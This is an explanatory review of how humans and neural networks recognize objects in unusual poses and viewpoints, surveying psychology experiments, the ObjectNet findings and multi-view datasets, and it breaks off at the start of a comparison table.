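# Object recognition under unusual poses and viewpoints in humans and neural networks

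## Pose, viewpoint and what recognition failures are said to show

Object recognition is the ability to tell what kind of thing is in view, such as a chair or a bus. A solid object looks different from different angles, so recognizing it means giving the same answer for many different images. People do this with little trouble, but neural networks, the programs that now do most computer vision, have often managed it only for ordinary views. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, showed computer-generated pictures of familiar objects to Inception-v3, a Google network that names what a photograph contains. The network labelled an upright fire truck correctly. After a small rotation, it labelled the truck a school bus with near-certain confidence, as Anh Nguyen, one of the researchers, told Gizmodo. It recognized a school bus seen from the front but had difficulty when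 the same bus was flipped over. It labelled other rotated vehicles as a bobsled, a punching bag or a parachute, according to Kunz (2019), in *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*. Stronger networks make similar errors. Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, found that the best of the 38 networks they tested confused a tank with a shield, a cannon with a harp and a chair with a plow.

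A self-driving car may meet a bus lying on its side, which is when a correct label matters most. Nguyen also mentioned household robots looking for keys and airport scanners checking bags, where objects lie at any angle. Recognition failures also matter scientifically because some neuroscientists use neural networks as models of human vision, and a network that fails where people succeed is a poor model in at least that respect.

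### Turning the object and moving the camera

An object's pose is its orientation relative to the camera, given by three angles called yaw, pitch and roll. If a chair faces the camera, yaw turns it about a vertical axis, bringing first its side and then its back into view. Pitch turns it about an axis that runs from left to right, so tipping the chair backwards shows the underside of the seat. Roll tips it sideways while it still faces the camera, which rotates its image but leaves the same surfaces visible.

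When the chair faces the camera, roll is an in-plane rotation, meaning a rotation about the line of sight. Yaw and pitch are rotations in depth (many papers write "out-of-plane"), which hide some surfaces and reveal others. This correspondence depends on the chair's orientation, because yaw, pitch and roll refer to the chair's own axes. If the chair stands in profile, tipping it backwards is the in-plane rotation, and leaning it sideways is a rotation in depth that exposes the underside or the top. A recognition system can undo an in-plane rotation by turning the picture back, but no operation on the pixels can restore a surface that is hidden from the camera.

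The meaning of "pose" varies a little. Alcorn and colleagues use "6D pose" to mean an object's position, given by three numbers, and its orientation, given by three angles. Most questions about unusual poses concern orientation alone.

Viewpoint is the position and direction of the camera relative to the object. Walking around a chair brings its back into view, as turning the chair does, but also changes the wall behind it. Tilting the camera rotates the room along with the chair. Abbas and Deny tested in-plane rotation both ways, turning only the object against an upright background and turning the whole image. Their weaker networks did better with the upright background and their best networks did better with the turned one, so the two tests are not interchangeable. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues varied object rotation, camera viewpoint and background separately in *ObjectNet*, a collection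 of photographs that people took in their own homes.

A canonical view is the view from which people most readily recognize an object or most often photograph it. Psychologists have measured it by asking people which view looks best, which view they imagine first, and which they name fastest. Another method is to count how often each view appears in photographs. *Learning about Canonical Views from Internet Image Collections* describes entering the names of objects from earlier psychological experiments into search engines and picking out the most common view of each by hand. Engineers sometimes use the word more loosely. In *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025), "canonical" means visually typical, so the canonical version of an upside-down photograph is the upright one.

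### Classifiers, encoders and their scores

An image classifier assigns a label to an image. The network takes the image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and computes a probability for every category on a fixed list. The probabilities add up to one. The label is the category with the highest probability, and researchers usually call that probability the network's confidence. A label given with high confidence can still be wrong, as the fire truck example shows.

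The list most often comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network ranks the correct category highest. Inception-v3 has a top-1 accuracy of 77.45% on ImageNet. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct category is among the network's five highest-ranked. Scores also depend on the number of options, since a random guess is right one time in a thousand with 1,000 categories and half the time with two.

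An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of numbers that other systems can use, for instance to classify the image or find similar ones. Work in computer vision now usually starts from a general-purpose encoder. According to *PoseBench* (2026), almost none of the methods for training these encoders include explicit information about pose or three-dimensional shape, so most of the pose information in an encoder's output is a by-product of training.

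Vision-language models train on images together with text. Some compute how well each of several candidate names fits a picture and choose the best fit. Others, including the large commercial chatbots, answer questions about an image in words. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested both types by having each model choose between an object's correct name and one wrong name. These models are also given images in unusual orientations outside the laboratory, such as documents scanned upside down (*Readable Yet Unpredictable*, 2026).

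An input is out-of-distribution when it is of a kind absent from the training data. This covers two cases that call for different behavior. If a classifier that has never seen a pangolin is given a picture of one, none of its labels is correct, and it may be sensible not to answer. With an overturned school bus, the network has learned the category and only the pose is new. Alcorn and colleagues stress that declining to answer doesn't solve the second case, because a correct label exists.

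Papers often report "a 30% drop" in accuracy without saying whether they mean percentage points or a percentage of the starting accuracy, which can mislead readers. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022), in *Objaverse*, a library of three-dimensional models, rendered each of many objects in 12 random orientations. One vision-language model gave the right category for 29.1% of the images, but it was right in at least one orientation for 52.3% of the objects. The gap is 23.2 percentage points, or 44% of the higher figure. A 23% fall from 52.3% would have left the score near 40%. The two measures agree only when the starting accuracy is 100%.

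### Invariance, tolerance and equivariance

Three words describe what may happen to a system's response when the input changes.

A response is invariant to a transformation if applying the transformation to the input leaves the response unchanged: *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*), where *x* is the input, *g* the transformation and *f* the response. A classifier that gives "chair" the same probability at every pose is invariant to pose.

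Viewpoint tolerance is the degree to which recognition, or the response of a neuron or network unit, persists when the viewpoint changes. A classifier that labels a chair correctly at 40° from upright and fails at 90° has some tolerance but is not viewpoint-invariant.

A representation *f* is equivariant if a transformation *g* of the input *x* changes the representation in a known, corresponding way *g*′, so that *f*(*gx*) = *g*′*f*(*x*). For example, if one number in the representation gives the direction a chair faces in degrees, turning the chair by 30° adds 30 to that number.

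For a rotation in depth, *x* in these formulas must be the object itself, not its picture, because the new picture contains surfaces that the old one lacks. A response that is invariant to pose contains no information about the pose, but a robot reaching for a mug needs that information to locate the handle. Naming an object and judging how far it has turned are therefore separate abilities. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) bases its tests on this distinction.

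### Why photographs favor certain views

Photographers tend to stand where the object is easy to make out. Deitke and colleagues remark that few people would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it. Gravity and habit further limit the poses that appear in photographs, since chairs mostly stand on their legs and buses on their wheels. If an object's orientation were random, its top would point within 30° of straight up only about 7% of the time, because that is the share of a sphere's surface within 30° of one pole.

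*How useful is photo-realistic rendering for visual learning?* (2016) measured the imbalance in two sets of photographs by plotting the horizontal angle from which each car was photographed. In both sets, the angles clustered around 0° and 180°. One set consisted entirely of street scenes taken from standing height. A network trained on that set to estimate a car's angle had a median error of 2° on photographs from the same set, but 29.5° on the more varied photographs in the other set. A network trained on the more varied set had a median error of 16° on those photographs.

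ImageNet also consists of pictures that people took, so it reflects, in the words of Alcorn and colleagues, "the aesthetic tendencies of their captors". Barbu and colleagues find that it often shows objects in few rotations and from few viewpoints. Because the test photographs come from the same source as the training photographs, a network can score highly on ImageNet with almost no test of how it responds to a toppled chair.

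The gap is also hard to fill. Most image distortions, such as blur, are easy to apply to existing photographs, and a network can train on the altered copies. Rotating an object in depth, however, requires either new photographs or three-dimensional models. In 2022, Abbas and Deny considered both impractical at the scale of the largest training sets, which held hundreds of millions of images or more.

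### From failure to representation

Researchers have drawn a large conclusion from errors like the fire truck. Alcorn and colleagues held that networks classify images well but are "still far from true object recognition". Set out in steps, the reasoning is this:

1. Humans recognize familiar objects in unusual poses with little loss of accuracy.
2. Neural networks lose much of their accuracy on such poses.
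3. The pose causes the loss, and not the background, the artificial look of rendered images or the choice of labels.
4. More training data of the same kind does not remove the loss.

Therefore, networks represent objects differently from humans.

Ollikka and colleagues come closest to asserting the whole argument. In their experiment, people with unlimited viewing time chose the right name for 98.9% of rotated objects, while five networks trained for image classification fell from 99.6% on upright objects to 67.1% on rotated ones. (Of the vision-language models they tested, Google's Gemini 1.5 did about as well as people.) The argument's two claims about accuracy establish the difference to be explained, and its other premises are meant to rule out explanations unrelated to representation.

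One such explanation is that the test itself causes the failure. A network trained on photographs might fail on a rendered, upside-down jeep because the jeep looks like something from a computer game, or because the road behind it no longer fits. Ollikka and colleagues tested this by showing the same three-dimensional model upright and rotated, both times without a background, so that in their view only the rotation could account for a difference. With objects turned no more than 10° from the canonical pose, the five networks scored between 91.1% and 100%, which is evidence against the rendering as the cause. Alcorn and colleagues made a similar check and found that Inception-v3 reached 83.23% on ordinary views of their rendered objects, somewhat above its score on ImageNet photographs. The labels also need checking, because a jeep seen from directly below could be almost any car, so an answer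 counted as an error may be a reasonable reading of the picture.

Another explanation is lack of experience. People have seen chairs from all sides and networks mostly have not, so the networks might use the same kind of representation as people and need only more examples. The argument therefore needs the premise that more data of the same kind would not be enough. Ollikka and colleagues point to a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram images whose accuracy still fell from 100% to 70.1% on unusual poses, which they say adds to earlier evidence that scale alone seems insufficient. This premise covers only more photographs of the sort people already take, and leaves open what effect renderings, or many views of each object, would have.

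All four premises are about a network's answers, so the conclusion about what goes on inside it is an inference to the best explanation. If poor tests and limited experience do not account for the difference in accuracy, a difference in representation is the remaining candidate. This difference could take several forms. Humans may rely on the overall arrangement of an object's parts where networks rely on local detail. Ollikka and colleagues favor this reading and illustrate it with a rotated stretcher that networks labelled a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matchsticks. Humans may also use extra processing time that a network with a fixed number of steps does not have. Or networks may lack information about three-dimensional shape, which is why Alcorn and colleagues suggest that future models should incorporate more of it.

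## How human recognition depends on viewpoint

The first premise of the argument is that people seldom misidentify familiar objects in unusual poses. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, usually by measuring how long people take to name a picture or compare two shapes. Speed and accuracy have to be considered separately, because people are often slower to recognize an object at an odd angle but still get it right.

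### Slower but still right

Palmer, Rosch and Chase introduced the idea of a canonical view in 1981. As Konkle (2011) summarizes their results, the view that people rated best, imagined and named fastest was usually a three-quarter view, which shows the front, side and top together. Naming slowed steadily as the object turned away from the canonical view, but errors stayed rare and were only slightly more frequent for the worst views, according to Bülthoff, Edelman and Tarr (1994), in *How are three-dimensional objects represented in the brain?*

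Some of the delay may come from finding the name. Liter and Bülthoff (1997), in *View canonicality affects naming but not name verification of common objects*, report no such effect when people only had to confirm a name. Ollikka and colleagues asked their participants to choose between two names, which is closer to this easier task.

The standard measurements for in-plane rotation come from Jolicoeur (1985), *The time to name disoriented natural objects*. Sixteen students named 36 watercolor drawings at six orientations, 60° apart. When they first saw the drawings, they took 129 milliseconds longer to name upside-down ones than upright ones. A second group named black-and-white outline drawings and took 280 milliseconds longer when the drawings were rotated by 120°. Across the three naming experiments, error rates, which included hesitations such as "hum-m-m" as well as wrong names, stayed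 between 2.5% and 5.3% at every orientation. Only in the third experiment did upright drawings produce clearly fewer errors, at 2.9% against 4.4% to 5.3% for rotated ones.

The extra time people needed to name rotated drawings shrank as they saw the same drawings again. To find out what people had learned, Jolicoeur had 36 students name one set of drawings for five rounds and a new set in the sixth. The full delay returned with the new set, so the students had learned something about the particular drawings rather than a general skill at handling rotation.

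Jolicoeur's participants had up to four seconds to look, and in the first experiment as long as they wanted. Their low error rates apply to those viewing conditions. *The effects of plane rotation on the recognition of brief masked pictures* (1998), however, reports that rotation makes recognition less efficient when another image quickly replaces the picture.

### Mental rotation

One explanation for the delay is that people rotate the object in their minds before they recognize it. The idea goes back to *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects* (Shepard and Metzler, 1971), which showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings of unfamiliar objects, each made of ten cubes joined into an arm with three right-angled bends. The participants pulled one lever if the two objects had the same shape and another if they differed. In the pairs that differed, one object was a mirror image of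 the other, so participants could not tell them apart by a distinctive detail.

For matching pairs, response time rose linearly with the angle between the two objects, from about one second at 0° to between four and six seconds at 180°, depending on the person. This is a rate of roughly 60° per second. Only 3.2% of responses were wrong. Rotations in depth took no longer than in-plane rotations, although they change the picture far more. Participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other.

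This task required people to tell a shape from its mirror image, which they don't need to do to name a chair. Jolicoeur therefore compared the two kinds of task by asking people whether a rotated drawing of an object, such as an animal, would face left or right if upright. Their response times rose about as steeply between 0° and 120° as the naming times had, and he concluded that naming a rotated object seen for the first time may also involve mental rotation.

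Similar slopes are weak evidence of a shared process, though. Lawson and her co-authors made objects appear to rotate, which speeded or slowed the left-right decision depending on the direction. It had no influence on naming time. The speeds are also hard to reconcile. Jolicoeur's outline drawings imply a rate of about 430° per second, seven times that of Shepard and Metzler's cube figures. His watercolors, at 102 milliseconds for 120°, imply nearly 1,200° per second, and Tarr and Pinker (1989), in *Mental Rotation and Orientation-Dependence in Shape Recognition*, consider even 1,000° per second too fast for mental rotation. (The colors may have helped people to identify the watercolors at any angle.)

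### Two theories of what people store

Psychologists used these delays as evidence about how people store objects in memory. In one family of theories, people remember an object as a structural description, which lists its parts and how they fit together. Marr and Nishihara proposed in 1978 that the visual system describes the parts relative to the object itself, for instance along its longest axis. In such a description, a chair's legs are below its seat even when the chair is upside down, so the same description applies in every pose.

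Biederman's recognition-by-components theory (1987) describes objects as arrangements of a small set of simple volumes called geons, such as bricks, cylinders and wedges. In 1993 he and Gerhardstein stated three conditions under which recognition should not depend on viewpoint. The object must divide into geons, its arrangement of geons must differ from those of the other objects in the task, and the viewer must be able to recover the same arrangement from both the old and new views.

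In the rival theories, memory contains particular views, and the visual system must match a new image to them. In alignment, it finds the transformation that aligns a stored view or model with the image, applies it and compares the two. In interpolation, it measures how similar the image is to each stored view and combines the results, so two stored views both help it recognize a view between them.

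Bülthoff and colleagues derive different predictions from these theories for a known object at an unfamiliar view:

| Theory | Response time | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Structural description | Constant while the same parts are visible | Constant while the same parts are visible |
| Alignment | Rises with the angle if the transformation is gradual | Low at every angle |
| Interpolation | May rise with distance from the nearest stored view | Rise with distance from the nearest stored view |

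Marr and Nishihara's theory doesn't clearly explain the steady slowdown in naming that Jolicoeur found. An in-plane rotation hides no part of an object, so its long axis should be equally easy to find at every angle. Constant performance is also weak evidence, because it has more than one explanation. People name ordinary letters almost equally fast at any orientation, but they may have either one general description of each letter or many stored views of it. To separate these possibilities, experimenters needed shapes that nobody had seen before.

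### Tests with unfamiliar objects

Tarr and Pinker taught people three letter-like figures called Kip, Kef and Kor, made of similar strokes in different arrangements. In one version of the experiment, twelve people practiced naming them at three orientations: upright, 105° and 210°. At first, each degree away from upright added 2.59 milliseconds to the response time. This fell to 0.49 milliseconds after twelve rounds.

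Then the figures appeared at 21 new orientations as well as the practiced ones. Over the first 96 trials, naming time rose by 4.02 milliseconds for each degree from the nearest practiced orientation, while naming at the practiced orientations stayed fast. If practice had produced a general description, people should have named the figures just as fast at the new orientations. Errors in this last stage were only about 1% to 3%. Tarr and Pinker concluded that people had stored the figures at the practiced orientations and mentally rotated new ones to match. This didn't explain why people seemed to rotate figures near 105° all the way to upright, although a practiced view was closer.

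These figures were flat, and changes in viewpoint mainly slowed recognition. Bülthoff and Edelman (1992) found that changes in viewpoint made people much less accurate at recognizing objects resembling bent wire. As Bülthoff and colleagues describe the experiment, people first watched an object rock back and forth by 15° around each of two viewpoints, which were 75° apart on a horizontal circle. They then saw single still images and decided whether each one showed that object, a task on which random answers would have been wrong half the time. They were wrong on 9.4% of views between the two training viewpoints, on 17.8% of views elsewhere on the circle, and on 26.9% of views above or below it.

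Interpolation predicts this order, but alignment has trouble explaining it because errors should have stayed low throughout. However, the order changed when the two training viewpoints lay one above the other. The three error rates were then 17.9%, 35.1% and 21.7%, so the views off the circle were no longer the hardest. Bülthoff and colleagues could account for this by weighting horizontal and vertical differences separately in their model, but they would be adjusting the model to fit the result. In a related experiment, showing the objects in stereo cut the mean error rate from 14.0% to 8.1%, but errors still depended on the angle, so missing depth information alone does not explain them.

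Wire objects are an extreme case of viewpoint dependence. Rock and DiVita found in 1987 that people's recognition of these objects fell to chance when they were rotated about 40° from a familiar view. When Farah and colleagues filled in the wires with a smooth clay surface, accuracy at comparable rotations was much higher. Error rates for bent wire therefore cannot be applied to solid objects such as chairs and buses.

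These findings support the idea that the networks fail because they lack experience. An adult who has seen a new shape from two directions often fails to recognize it from a third, much as a classifier fails on a pose missing from its training images.

### The dispute over everyday objects

Biederman and Gerhardstein used familiar objects to challenge the evidence for stored views. Their participants named line drawings of common objects, then later named them again, sometimes with the objects rotated in depth. The second naming was almost as fast from the new angle as from the old one, and faster than for a different object with the same name. In *Rotating objects to recognize them*, Tarr (1995) reports his and Bülthoff's objection that people already have many views of familiar objects in memory, so stored views would also produce constant naming times. He also argued that the unfamiliar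 objects in Biederman and Gerhardstein's other experiments may have contained features that identified them from any angle.

Hayward and Tarr (1997), in *Testing conditions for viewpoint invariance in object recognition*, then made objects that met all three of Biederman and Gerhardstein's conditions. People still became slower and less accurate as the difference in viewpoint grew, both when they named the objects and when they compared two shown one after the other. Biederman and Bar (2000) replied that these effects were modest and could have come from the objects themselves. In many poses, they wrote, it was hard to separate the smaller geon from the larger one, and Hayward and Tarr's objects were harder to tell apart than the ones Biederman and Bar used. But if slight difficulty in making out the parts is enough to impair recognition across viewpoints, the conditions for invariance will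 often fail outside the laboratory too.

A result from Jolicoeur and Milliken also needs explaining if people recognize objects from stored views. They had people name a mixed series of objects, some shown only upright and others at several orientations. Later, rotation impaired naming less than before, and the improvement was equal for both groups of objects. Participants had not seen the upright-only objects rotated earlier in the experiment, so they could not have stored new rotated views of them.

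Biederman and his critics disagree partly because they studied different tasks. Bülthoff and colleagues note that viewpoint often has little effect when people decide what kind of thing they are looking at, such as a cat, but normally has a clear effect when they must tell similar individuals apart. Biederman mostly studied the first task, while his critics mostly studied the second. ImageNet's labels include both broad kinds and close relatives such as breeds of dog, so a single human accuracy figure for "unusual poses" would combine tasks that viewpoint affects differently.

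The theories also moved closer together. In a 1992 version of Biederman's theory, which he developed with Hummel, memory holds a separate structural description of an object for each range of views that shows the same parts. Tarr thought it almost certain that several recognition mechanisms coexist. The two sides still disagreed about how recognition declines as the viewpoint changes. On Biederman's account, performance should drop suddenly when a part appears or disappears, while on the stored-views account it should fall gradually with the angle. The decline in Hayward and Tarr's data appears gradual, but the question remains open because Biederman and Bar objected to the objects they used.

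### Views that defeat people

Both theories predict that people will fail to recognize objects from some views. The standard example is a long object seen end-on. Its main axis shrinks to almost nothing in the picture, an effect called foreshortening, which removes most of the information about how the parts are arranged. Bülthoff and colleagues give a milder example, a tricycle that is hard to identify from an unusual angle but obvious to anyone who has been told what it is. Faces are a special difficulty, since people recognize them poorly upside down even though every feature is visible.

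Lawson, Humphreys and Jolicoeur (2000), in *The Combined Effects of Plane Disorientation and Foreshortening on Picture Naming*, found that foreshortening and in-plane rotation each made familiar objects harder to identify. The two effects did not interact in naming, so rotating a picture in its own plane impaired naming about as much whether or not the object was foreshortened. A test that varies only one of them will therefore miss part of the difficulty people have with unusual views.

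People recognize common objects accurately when they have time to look and the view shows enough of the object's structure. A test with random poses will include some views that show too little. For those images, the experimenter has to measure human accuracy and judge the network against that rather than against a perfect score.

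## Photographs with controlled rotation, viewpoint and background

The third premise of the argument is that networks fail because of the pose itself, not the background or some other feature of the test. Ordinary photographs are a poor test because pose and background are correlated in them. An upright chair, for example, is usually on a floor and often beside a table. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues tried to remove such correlations by telling people exactly how to take each photograph in ObjectNet.

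### The design of ObjectNet

The photographers were workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and they used their own phones and belongings. Each worker chose an object they had from a list of ten, then received instructions on how to turn it, which room to put it in and where to photograph it from. Barbu and colleagues chose each setting at random from 50 rotations, four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom and washroom) and three viewpoints (from above, at 45° and from the side), so a teapot might be photographed on its side in a bedroom.

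Because rotations are hard to describe in words, the phone displayed a box with two labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from an ordinary position to the required one, and the box then stayed on the camera screen while the worker lined up the object with it. Workers saw no example pictures of the object, since these might have influenced which object they chose. Workers could match the target rotation to within about 20°.

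The team received 95,824 images from 5,982 workers and kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. In 23% of the images, the worker had photographed a picture on a screen instead of a real object. The checkers rejected an image only if it clearly broke the rules, so they did not exclude images merely because the object was hard to recognize.

ObjectNet covers 313 classes of household object, 113 of which also appear in ImageNet. It has no training set, and its terms forbid training networks on its images. In some ways it is easier than ImageNet, because the object is usually near the center of the picture and mostly unobstructed.

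### A loss of 40 to 45 points

Barbu and colleagues tested six classifiers from 2012 to 2018, all trained on ImageNet, on the 113 classes that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. Top-1 and top-5 accuracy were both 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet photographs of the same classes. ResNet-152, one of the six, had a top-1 accuracy of 29% on ObjectNet. The later classifiers did better on both collections but did not close the gap. Networks trained on far more data have since scored much higher on ObjectNet. In a preliminary test, seven people listed the objects in the photographs with about 95% accuracy. The images they consistently got wrong mostly showed unusual examples of an object or views that revealed too little of it.

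Photographs taken at home on a phone also differ from ImageNet images in general appearance, such as lighting and sharpness. If these differences caused the loss in accuracy, training on a few ObjectNet images should recover much of it. Barbu and colleagues made one exception to their rule against training on ObjectNet and retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of its images. Accuracy on the shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight images per class, and to 50% with 64. On eleven other image collections, eight images per class had raised accuracy by about 37 points on average. Barbu and colleagues conclude that ObjectNet is hard because of its varied rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. However, retraining only the last layer leaves the earlier layers unchanged, so the experiment does not show how much a network could learn from such images.

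To separate the three factors, they compared ResNet-152's accuracy across the settings. For each class, they ranked the four rooms from best to worst, then averaged the ranked scores over all classes. They did the same for rotations and viewpoints. The best and worst settings differed by about 20 points for rotation and 15 points each for viewpoint and background. When they kept only the better settings, accuracy returned to nearly its ImageNet level.

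These gaps probably overstate the effects, because ranking the settings by score makes chance differences look like real ones. With about 40 photographs of each class per room, a network with a 29% chance of being right on any photograph would still score nearly 15 points higher in its best room than in its worst, on average. Chance differences are smaller for classes that the network almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. The figure for rotation is even harder to interpret, since each class has only about three photographs for each of the 50 rotations. The results therefore don't establish that rotation matters more than the room.

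### Why pose is hard to isolate

Because workers received their rotations and rooms independently and at random, a difference in accuracy between two rotations is unlikely to be due to the choice of room. But the loss of 40 to 45 points comes from comparing ObjectNet with ImageNet, and these differ in rotation, viewpoint, background, clutter and the particular objects. It is also hard to vary rotation, viewpoint or background while holding the other two fixed, because their settings make 600 combinations and a class has about 160 photographs, so most combinations have none. A direct test of the third premise would need pairs of photographs that differ only in how someone has turned the object, and ObjectNet's design does not provide them.

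Rotation and viewpoint also overlap, because an object's pose relative to the camera depends on both. An upright mug photographed from above shows the same surfaces as a mug on its side photographed with its opening toward the camera, yet ObjectNet lists the two pictures under different rotations and viewpoints. Averaging over all photographs with one rotation therefore mixes easy and difficult poses.

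Photographs of objects in unusual rotations probably also contain more hands and props. A chair stands on its legs by itself, but somebody must hold or prop up a teapot that points straight down, and workers had no instructions about how to do this.

### Cropping to the object

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification*, argued that part of the loss came from photographs containing several objects, which has little to do with rotation. Most ImageNet photographs show a single object, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. If the target is a banana on a table, a network that answers "table" is marked wrong even though there is a table in the picture. To avoid this, Borji drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 photographs from the shared classes and gave networks only what was inside the box.

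Borji's accuracy on cropped photographs was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for whole photographs. His own scores for whole photographs were lower than theirs, possibly because the two teams prepared the images differently. When he used the same code for both versions, cropping raised accuracy by 20 to 30 points. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% to 70.3%. Even if cropping added 30 points to the best scores Barbu and colleagues reported, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

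Cropping does not turn the object or reveal new surfaces, so pose alone cannot explain the part of the loss that cropping recovers. Cropping also does not isolate the effect of the room, because it removes competing objects along with the background and enlarges the target.

The remaining 15 points may not all come from pose either. While drawing the boxes, Borji found photographs with wrong labels, objects in dim light and objects half covered by the hand holding them. Some classes are also easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets, or sandals and running shoes. The photographs that ResNet-152 found hard looked hard for people too, although Borji judged this by eye without testing anyone.

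Borji also trained three copies of a smaller network on 700 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with every object outlined. The first was trained on whole photographs, the second on images cropped to boxes around the objects, and the third on objects cut out along their outlines and placed on a dark background. Their accuracy on 300 new photographs was 66.9%, 78% and 80.3%, respectively. When Borji rotated the test images in-plane, the copy trained on cut-out objects performed best and the copy trained on whole photographs performed worst, so a network's tolerance of rotation depends partly on how much background its training images contain.

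### Objects in unusual surroundings

Surroundings can make an object harder to recognize even when its pose is ordinary. In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested this in computer-generated rooms by moving an object to an unlikely place, enlarging it, or raising it 25 centimeters so that it floated. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds and then typed the object's name. Each change made them less accurate. They were slightly worse at recognizing small floating objects than small objects with no surroundings. Objects in unusual poses often lack their normal support too, so the pose and the missing support may both make them hard to recognize in photographs.

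Bomatter and colleagues also used photographs with an object pasted into a different scene, and took the human scores for these from *Putting visual object recognition in context* (2019). People identified the largest objects correctly 88.7% of the time in the original photograph, 77.4% with minimal surroundings and 59.0% in a scene that did not suit the object. Bomatter and colleagues' own network, which processes the object and its surroundings separately, fell from 92.9% in the original photograph to 66.4% in the unsuitable scene. With such brief viewing, people lost about as much accuracy as this network did.

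Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, found a much larger difference between people and a network. They first measured how strongly pairs of objects go together in COCO. If *p*(*a*) is the share of photographs that contain object *a*, and *p*(*a*, *b*) is the share that contain both *a* and *b*, their score is

log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))] ÷ −log *p*(*a*, *b*).

The score is 0 if the objects appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they only ever appear together. Toasters and microwaves score high, toasters and cars score low, and toasters and giraffes never appear together. An image generator then produced realistic scenes with chosen combinations of objects.

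People listed everything they could identify in 200 of these scenes. They named the target object in 98.3% of scenes where it appeared alone, and in 97.3% of scenes where it appeared with objects that never accompany it in COCO. A classifier built on DINOv3, a general-purpose encoder, found 98% of targets when they appeared alone and 67% when they appeared with such objects.

This comparison changes the number of objects as well as their familiarity, but Gairola and colleagues also tested the classifier on scenes with familiar companions. They used the F1 score, which has a maximum of 100 and penalizes both missed objects and false reports. As the number of companions rose from zero to four, the score fell from 91.3 to 88.6 with familiar companions and from 92.0 to 48.0 with unusual ones. Crowding therefore explains little of the loss. The recipe for these scenes did not specify unusual poses,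 so a network can fail badly on an object just because of what is next to it.

The effect is smaller in real photographs. Gairola and colleagues split COCO images into those with typical and atypical combinations of objects, and most models they tested scored 5 to 11 points lower on the atypical ones. More training data did not reliably narrow the gap, which was 9.5 points for CLIP, a vision-language model trained on 400 million images with captions, and 11.0 points for a version trained on about two billion.

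Changing the content of the training images was more effective. X-Paste, an existing method, cuts out objects and pastes them into other training photographs. In generated scenes, it raised the share of targets that the DINOv3 classifier found among objects they rarely appear with from 67% to 96%. Gairola and colleagues then changed the method to favor pairing the main object with objects that rarely appear with it. This raised the figure to 97%, so most of the gain came from ordinary pasting. On real photographs, the gap between typical and atypical pairings shrank from 5.5 points to 4.1 with X-Paste and 3.9 with the new method. The larger gains on generated scenes may partly reflect training on generated images, since X-Paste pastes in some generated objects and the new method also trains on a few scenes from the same generator as the test.

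Here, training on new images removed most of the failure on the generated scenes without any change to the network's architecture. A failure that can be mostly fixed this way is weak evidence that networks cannot represent objects as people do.

### Turntables and walk-around videos

Finding the angle at which a network stops recognizing a particular mug requires many pictures of the same mug. ObjectNet doesn't have these, but several other collections do.

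Borji, Izadi and Itti (2015), in *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?*, describe a collection now called iLab-20M, the source of the smaller iLab-2M. They placed toy vehicles on a turntable that moved in steps of 45°, under a semicircular arch with eleven cameras. With five lighting conditions and three focus settings, this gave 1,320 images of each toy on each background. The backgrounds were printed satellite pictures, chosen to suit the toy, such as water for boats. The turntable and camera positions give the pose, so nobody has to estimate it from the picture. The RGB-D Object Dataset applies the same idea to real household items. According to *Pose Augmentation* (2020), it contains videos of 300 objects, each making a full turn in front of a camera at three heights.

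Photographs of an object on a turntable don't show its underside and normally show it the right way up. *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* (2018) avoids both limitations by having people hold each object in front of them and turn it through two full revolutions per clip. The collection has only 12 categories, its animals and vehicles are toys or scale models, and the person's hand is visible.

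For larger collections, researchers asked people to move the camera instead. For *Common Objects in 3D* (CO3D), Reizenstein, Shapovalov and colleagues (2021) had workers put an object on a solid surface and film it while walking in a full circle around it. This produced nearly 19,000 videos in 50 categories. Structure-from-motion software then worked out the camera's positions by following points in the scene from frame to frame. These positions are relative to one another, so they do not show which side of a chair is its front. Some of the videos also contain little change of viewpoint, according to *Unsupervised Learning of Category-Level 3D Pose from Object-Centric Videos* (2024).

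The MVImgNet dataset (Yu, Xu and colleagues, *MVImgNet*, 2023) is much larger, with 6.5 million frames from 219,188 videos according to *Advances in 3D Generation* (2024). Its videos go only part of the way around each object. The uCO3D dataset (Liu, Tayal and colleagues, *UnCommon Objects in 3D*, 2025) has 170,000 videos in 1,070 categories, and these again go full circle. The workers who filmed them moved the phone up and down in a wave as they walked, which added views from different heights.

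To compare the same pose across different chairs, researchers also need labels that refer to the chair's own front and top. In the older method, a person lines up a computer model with the object in each photograph. ImageNet3D has labels of this kind for about 86,000 images. For *Every9D-22M*, Sommer, Akopyan and Kortylewski (2026) needed far less manual labelling because they marked the front and top of only about 1,000 reference objects from uCO3D. Software aligned similar objects to these and copied the labels to every frame, and people then checked each object from three sides. The dataset has 22.8 million labelled images in 630 categories. In a sample of 125 training objects, 92.8% of the labels were within 30° of the correct orientation and 85.6% within 15°. Most of the larger errors involved objects with no clear front, such as a phone that was switched off.

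The last column of this table follows partly from how people took or chose the pictures.

| Collection | Angles covered | Source of pose labels | Missing or rare views |
|---|---|---|---|
| iLab-20M | 8 turntable positions, 11 cameras | Known positions of the equipment | Undersides, toppled vehicles |
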